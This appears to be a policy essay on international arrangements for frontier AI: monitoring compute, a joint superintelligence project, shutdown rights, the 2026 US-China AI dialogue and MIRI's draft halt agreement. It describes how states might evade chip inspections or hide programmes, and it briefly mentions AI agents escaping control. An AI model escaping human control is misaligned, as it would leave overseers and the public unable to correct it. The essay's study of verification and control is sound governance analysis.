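Members would begin by declaring their chips and moving all large clusters into monitored data centres. Most AI computing power already sits in relatively few large sites, so inspectors could find the bulk of it. Smuggled chips are the main gap. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate for China are about 1.3 million chips apart, which is 13 times the upper end of what Barnett says a frontier model may require. China would have to admit owning chips it was not supposed to have, so the United States might need to promise not to punish the buyers.

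New chips are easier to track because few factories can make the best ones. This advantage will shrink as China builds its own chip industry. Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too, and the inspectors might learn how advanced Chinese chipmaking is.

The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. Inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work, such as answering customers' questions, without learning commercial or military secrets. A state might find a way to fool the monitoring devices, and even a rival that only suspected this would stop relying on them.

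Members could then show inspectors everything running on their chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the power was off. This requires no new technology, but the chips would earn no money while they were off.

Hidden sites are the hardest to rule out. A government might keep foreign inspectors out of its military bases even if they contained no AI chips, and its rivals could not tell whether they did. Barnett suggests interviewing AI researchers regularly about their work. Only a small number of people can advance frontier AI, so others might notice if a dozen of them disappeared to work in a secret laboratory. Once AI systems can do the research by themselves, missing researchers will no longer be a useful clue.

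Better algorithms would make all these checks harder. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by between three and 60 times a year. If a system takes 100,000 chips to train today, 1,000 chips could do the same job in a little over four years at the slowest rate, and in just over a year at the fastest. Inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters. The joint project would add to this problem, because its researchers would be looking for better algorithms and could take them home.

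### How members could still race

A country could join the project and keep a secret programme. Membership might help that programme, since the country's scientists would learn the project's methods, much as Klaus Fuchs learned about the bomb at Los Alamos. One of them could also copy a finished model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive. The country would then need very few chips to run the model, since, according to Barnett, a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

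Barnett thinks governments should prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, because if one were stolen, nobody could check that the thief had deleted every copy. A joint superintelligence project would try to build a model at least as powerful, so it would have to monitor the chips that could run its model as well as those that could train a new one.

A large stake in the project would make cheating less attractive. Suppose a member thinks a secret programme would have a 60% chance of winning if undetected, but that the member would lose everything if caught. By the square-root rule, a member with a 20% share should stay honest if it thinks the chance of being caught is above about 25%. For a member with a 0.9% share, that threshold rises to about 84%. A project with poor inspectors would therefore have to offer larger shares.

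Members could also prepare to race without breaking any rules. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips before restrictions take effect. They could build spare power stations, subsidise chip factories or keep their best researchers at home. A government could defend each of these as insurance in case the project failed, but its partners would see a country getting ready to leave and might start preparing too, so the security dilemma would continue inside the project.

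Finally, a host could send soldiers into a data centre and try to take the shared system, despite safeguards such as MacAskill's kill switches and split weights. The host would be most tempted just before the system was finished, because it would have the most to gain and might believe it no longer needed the others.

### Shared rights to shut everything down

A more drastic arrangement would place most of the world's frontier compute under one international organisation, in a few remote and closely monitored sites. Several governments would be able to shut the sites down. Countries would run approved work there and might later receive computing time by quota, so that populous countries got more than they have today. The organisation could punish a country that cheated by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and in the worst cases to general computing power.

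Suppose 30% of the members could switch a site off without the organisation's consent. In a group of nine, three governments would be enough, compared with six in Bostrom's example. This would protect a minority from a majority that had captured the organisation, but three governments could also threaten a shutdown to get concessions on something else, such as trade. The rule would have to count countries rather than equity, because with the shares in MacAskill's plan, the United States could shut down everything alone, while China could not.

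Shutdown rights could also help a member that cheats. A member with 100,000 hidden chips could vote to switch off the shared sites, claiming to be worried about safety, and continue training at home while everyone else waited. The switches work only on chips that members have declared or that have a switch built in, so a project that relied on them would still need to find hidden chips.

If most advanced chips were in these sites, banks and hospitals would depend on them, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could cut them all off. The members would therefore need separate switches for frontier training. Governments could keep missiles as a last resort in case someone captured the organisation, but bombing sites in a nuclear-armed country would be dangerous even if they were far from cities.

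The European Coal and Steel Community is an encouraging precedent for pooling a strategic industry. France proposed it in May 1950, five years after the war with Germany, and its institutions were working by August 1952. But its six members did not include two rival superpowers, and the United States protected all of them. A similar organisation for compute would require the United States and China to hand over their most valuable chips while they still distrusted each other. Shared switches could make this less frightening, but they would not give a confident front-runner a reason to hand over its chips in the first place.

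### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk regularly about AI. But they have not announced any plan to pool money, chips or researchers in a joint project, or any limit on what either country may train.

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials thought the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives China a reason to disclose little.

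The dialogue began in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, with Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in charge. By the time Xi visited Washington, they had held a first session and exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two governments then announced that they would meet again by the end of November and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it. The countries had extended their trade truce by only two months, to January 2027, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

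The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which makes them sound closer to a joint project than they are. As *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general; the term in the Chinese text is "AI Dialogue".

The subjects are mostly dangers neither government wants. Bessent mentioned AI agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak. In a speech in November, he said the two countries expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. Rendall and colleagues think cooperation on safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They point out that the United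 States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included the agreement, according to VOA. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. The article adds that President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands.

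The day after the meeting, Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. Neither government has said how it would monitor the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A joint project would need far more, including access to the military sites where a member could hide a secret programme.

The talks have not slowed the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and on renting them abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times.

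The incident channel could still help two countries that are racing. If a Chinese data centre failed during a training run and Beijing suspected sabotage, American officials could use the channel to deny it and share what they knew before China retaliated.

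## Whether a joint halt copes better with a state outside

Governments could also try to end the race by agreeing that nobody will build superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. A major power might refuse to join a halt, just as it might refuse to join a project. The members would then have stopped while a rival kept building.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would form an Executive Council, decide by consensus and admit other members if they chose.

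Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which is also MAGIC's limit and about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not easily break the main limit.

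The agreement would also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they think that without the ban, better algorithms would eventually let developers train dangerous models below the limit.

If members suspected a secret site, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so under the draft, China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both countries could still use their own spies and satellites, and would receive everything the coalition's technical staff learned.

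### Which refusals the agreement could survive

Scher and colleagues state that no agreement would be viable unless both the United States and China joined. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A halt therefore needs the same two members as a joint project meant to end the race.

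Members would not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, and could stop them from renting chips. MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services from those countries and offering computing time to countries that join. Researchers who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest. If a country still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members would promise one another not to treat such an attack as aggression, but the country under attack would not have made that promise.

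A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. China or the United States could withstand much more pressure than North Korea.

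MIRI argues that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker" if the coalition controls the chip supply. But the coalition it describes already includes the United States and China, and MIRI considers it vital that every country with a very large number of chips join. The table uses the processing speeds that Scher and colleagues assume and shows how much the number of chips matters.

| Refuser's chips, in H100-equivalents | Time to complete the largest run members allow | Largest run it could complete in a year |
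|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 30 times the members' limit |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 300 times the limit |
| 2 million, roughly China's total at the end of 2025 | 8 minutes | 60,000 times the limit |

The bottom row is an upper bound, because nobody could link all of China's chips into one machine. If a small state stayed outside the halt, the coalition could wait for its chips to wear out, but China makes its own chips and could replace them.

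### What members would gain by stopping

If the members stopped, an outside state would no longer have to worry that their next model might give them a decisive advantage. It would also have no new models from them to steal or imitate.

Members would also find it easier to prove that they had stopped than to prove that they were being careful. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power, but they would struggle to judge whether a joint project was testing its models well enough.

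Violations of a halt would also be easier to define. Under the draft, members would treat any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. In a joint project, some very large training runs would be legal, and a member caught running one elsewhere could claim that it was part of the shared work. The draft's research ban is less clear because it covers work that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence, and governments could argue for months over whether a better way to train a medical model qualifies.

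MIRI's *The Coalition* compares superintelligence to past threats that brought enemies together. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against the Islamic State in Iraq. In both cases the enemy was already attacking, whereas many governments do not yet believe that superintelligence is dangerous, or may think it is dangerous only if a rival has it. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, rejects the latter view in the online magazine *Persuasion*, arguing that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, developing a technology that could overpower any government.

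### What members would lose

The members of a joint halt would give up their lead. If China refused to stop, it would soon catch up with the United States and then move ahead. Unlike a halted coalition, a joint project could slow down and still finish first.

A country that refused to halt would also have more to gain, since it would be the only one still trying to build superintelligence. With nobody racing it, it could take its time, but it might instead hurry and hide its work for fear that the coalition would attack before it finished.

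The example from Roussel and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the two arrangements. An outsider racing against a careful front-runner had a 38% chance of winning, and the overall risk of catastrophe was a little under 6%. If the front-runner halted instead and did nothing to stop the outsider, the outsider would presumably finish eventually, and the risk would be 15%, the figure for an outsider that races and wins. A halt would be safer only if its members could keep the outsider's chance of finishing below 38%.

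That comparison assumes that a careful project would be perfectly safe. If the project had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe when it won, the halt would be safer as long as the outsider's chance of finishing was below about 59%. If care made no difference, and the project's risk was also 15%, the halt would be safer unless the outsider was certain to finish. People who doubt that more testing would make superintelligence safe therefore have good reason to prefer a halt, even one that leaves a state outside. But the calculation covers only accidents. A government that feared Chinese domination as much as a catastrophe would prefer the halt only if the outsider's chance of finishing was much lower.

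Countries that refused to join would cause some problems even if none got close to building superintelligence. MIRI expects companies in countries outside the agreement to undercut companies inside it, which would then lobby their governments to leave. The first members would also have to pay for monitoring everyone else.

### Whether a joint project should be exempt

A halt can coexist with a joint project if the project is exempt. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training above a set amount of compute. *Taking control* proposes exempting MAGIC from such a cap.

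Critics object that exempting MAGIC defeats the purpose of the cap. Governments would impose a cap because nobody, including an international organisation, knows how to build superintelligence safely. Exceeding the cap would be as dangerous for MAGIC as for anyone else, unless the limit were low enough that exceeding it was safe, in which case countries would want to exceed it for their own projects. A ban with no exceptions is also easier to defend to a government that wants to build, because that government would not have to let someone else build instead.

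Supporters can reply that an exempt project would be safer because it would have a monopoly. A company that waited ten years for a proof of safety would lose its market, but a monopoly like the one Hausenloy and colleagues propose could wait because it would have no competitors.

This is a good reply as long as every country able to race keeps to the cap. Even without a rival, the project's managers would have budgets to justify and governments waiting for new medicines, so someone outside the project would need the power to stop it.

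Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, has since taken a harder line. In a June 2026 article in Persuasion, he calls an international prohibition the only solution and does not propose an exempt project. He would have members deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. These might work against a country that needed foreign chips, but the United States already uses all three against China.

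### Middle powers that stop first

Most plans for a halt begin with the United States and China, but middle powers could bind themselves first and then press those two countries to join. In one design, the agreement would take effect only once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population, so that early signatories would not have to confront a superpower almost alone.

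The population condition would be harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people. They would need India to join, or several countries the size of Brazil and Indonesia.

Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-member countries. If an outsider's research crossed agreed red lines, members would jointly impose sanctions, then an embargo and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. Because all members would respond alike, the outsider could not easily punish just one of them.

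The designers hope that pressure to join would build as the coalition grew. If China joined first, the United States would be cut off from China's market as well as everyone else's, and China would face the same if the United States joined first. Each would then have a reason not to be the last one outside.

This plan would be cheaper than Leicht's $500 billion project and would not add a third racer. But it has the same weakness, because the United States could pressure members to leave one by one. The coalition could impose heavy penalties on members that left, but few governments would give up American protection for a treaty that no superpower had signed. The plan would also have to work early, because a superpower that thought superintelligence was a year or two away might accept a year of isolation to get it.

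Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have called for binding limits, up to a ban, but no government has adopted the idea. Forethought advises middle powers to do nearly the opposite, by helping the United States beat China and using American dependence on them to negotiate good terms. That might protect them if the race is going to happen anyway, but it would strengthen one side. A country could hardly do this while also threatening the United States with an embargo.

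### How the spread of AI makes both harder

A joint project and a joint halt both get harder as more countries become able to build advanced AI. Barnett notes that a deal could currently start with the United States and China, which lead in AI and could each bring in their allies. If four or five countries could reach the frontier, a deal would have to satisfy more governments, and more of them could refuse. It would also be harder to reach if countries were less clearly divided between American and Chinese allies.

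The number of countries that might refuse to join matters more for a halt than for a joint project. A joint project far ahead of three small rivals might still finish first, but a halt would fail if any one of the three built superintelligence. If each had a 90% chance of staying out of the race or being stopped, and the chances were independent, the halt would have a 73% chance of holding. With six such countries, that would fall to 53%.

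Developers are also learning to train models across many small sites. Barnett notes that such a network could use a lot of compute in total even if each cluster were too small to need monitoring. Members of a halt could lower the size limit or look for suspicious internet traffic, but they would have to watch many more people. A joint project would need the same surveillance to protect its monopoly.

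Barnett rates these changes by how easily governments could undo them. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, but the discovery of a more efficient training method or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. Nobody can say in advance which discovery will make control impossible. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, for example by requiring new chips to report their location and by renting computing power to small buyers instead of selling them chips. Governments could do both before deciding between a halt and a project.

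### Halting first and building later

A halt could also come before a joint project. Scher and colleagues say governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving safety problems, experts agreed on the methods, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. They describe six stages as one possible path, not a recommendation. The last column of the table follows from what each stage involves.

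| Stage | What governments would do | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations | Promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals or elections, and start tracking chips | Little trust, since nobody has to slow down |
| 2. Disclosure | Report on their most dangerous systems each year and announce large training runs | Honesty that the other side can only partly check |
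| 3. Negotiation | Agree on limits and test ways to monitor chips | Access to each other's data centres |
| 4. Halt | Put the agreement into force | Both leaders stop, and members can restrain any refuser |
| 5. Preparation | Work on safety, unemployment and concentration of power | Progress without training much more capable models |
| 6. Building | Use what they have learned to build superintelligence | A shared test of safety and terms that both leaders accept |

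The United States and China have reached part of the second stage with their channel for AI incidents. They have not agreed to announce training runs.

In the fifth stage, researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems more capable than any they could train. The draft might offer a way around this, because it lets the coalition allow larger training runs for safety evaluations if neither the United States nor China objects. Researchers could then test each method on a slightly more capable model before going further. Each exception would raise the same objection as MAGIC's exception, though on a smaller scale.

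Either leader could also block the sixth stage, because lifting the halt would need both votes. A country that expected a poor share of a joint project could keep the halt going indefinitely, or until it got better terms.

A long halt would probably reduce the American lead, since methods spread and old chips wear out. If the two countries' chances in a renewed race became more even, they would have more to bargain over under the square-root rule. But the United States would expect this and might refuse to stop until it had a guaranteed share, so the two governments might have to settle the main terms of the project before the halt began.

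Chips could also pile up during the halt, and the project might then jump from small models to very large ones within weeks. To prevent this, the draft lets the Executive Council cap chip production, and the project could raise its training limit in steps. It would have time to go in steps only if every country able to race was still inside the agreement. If one had stayed out and was getting close to superintelligence, the members would probably skip the fifth stage and start building at once.
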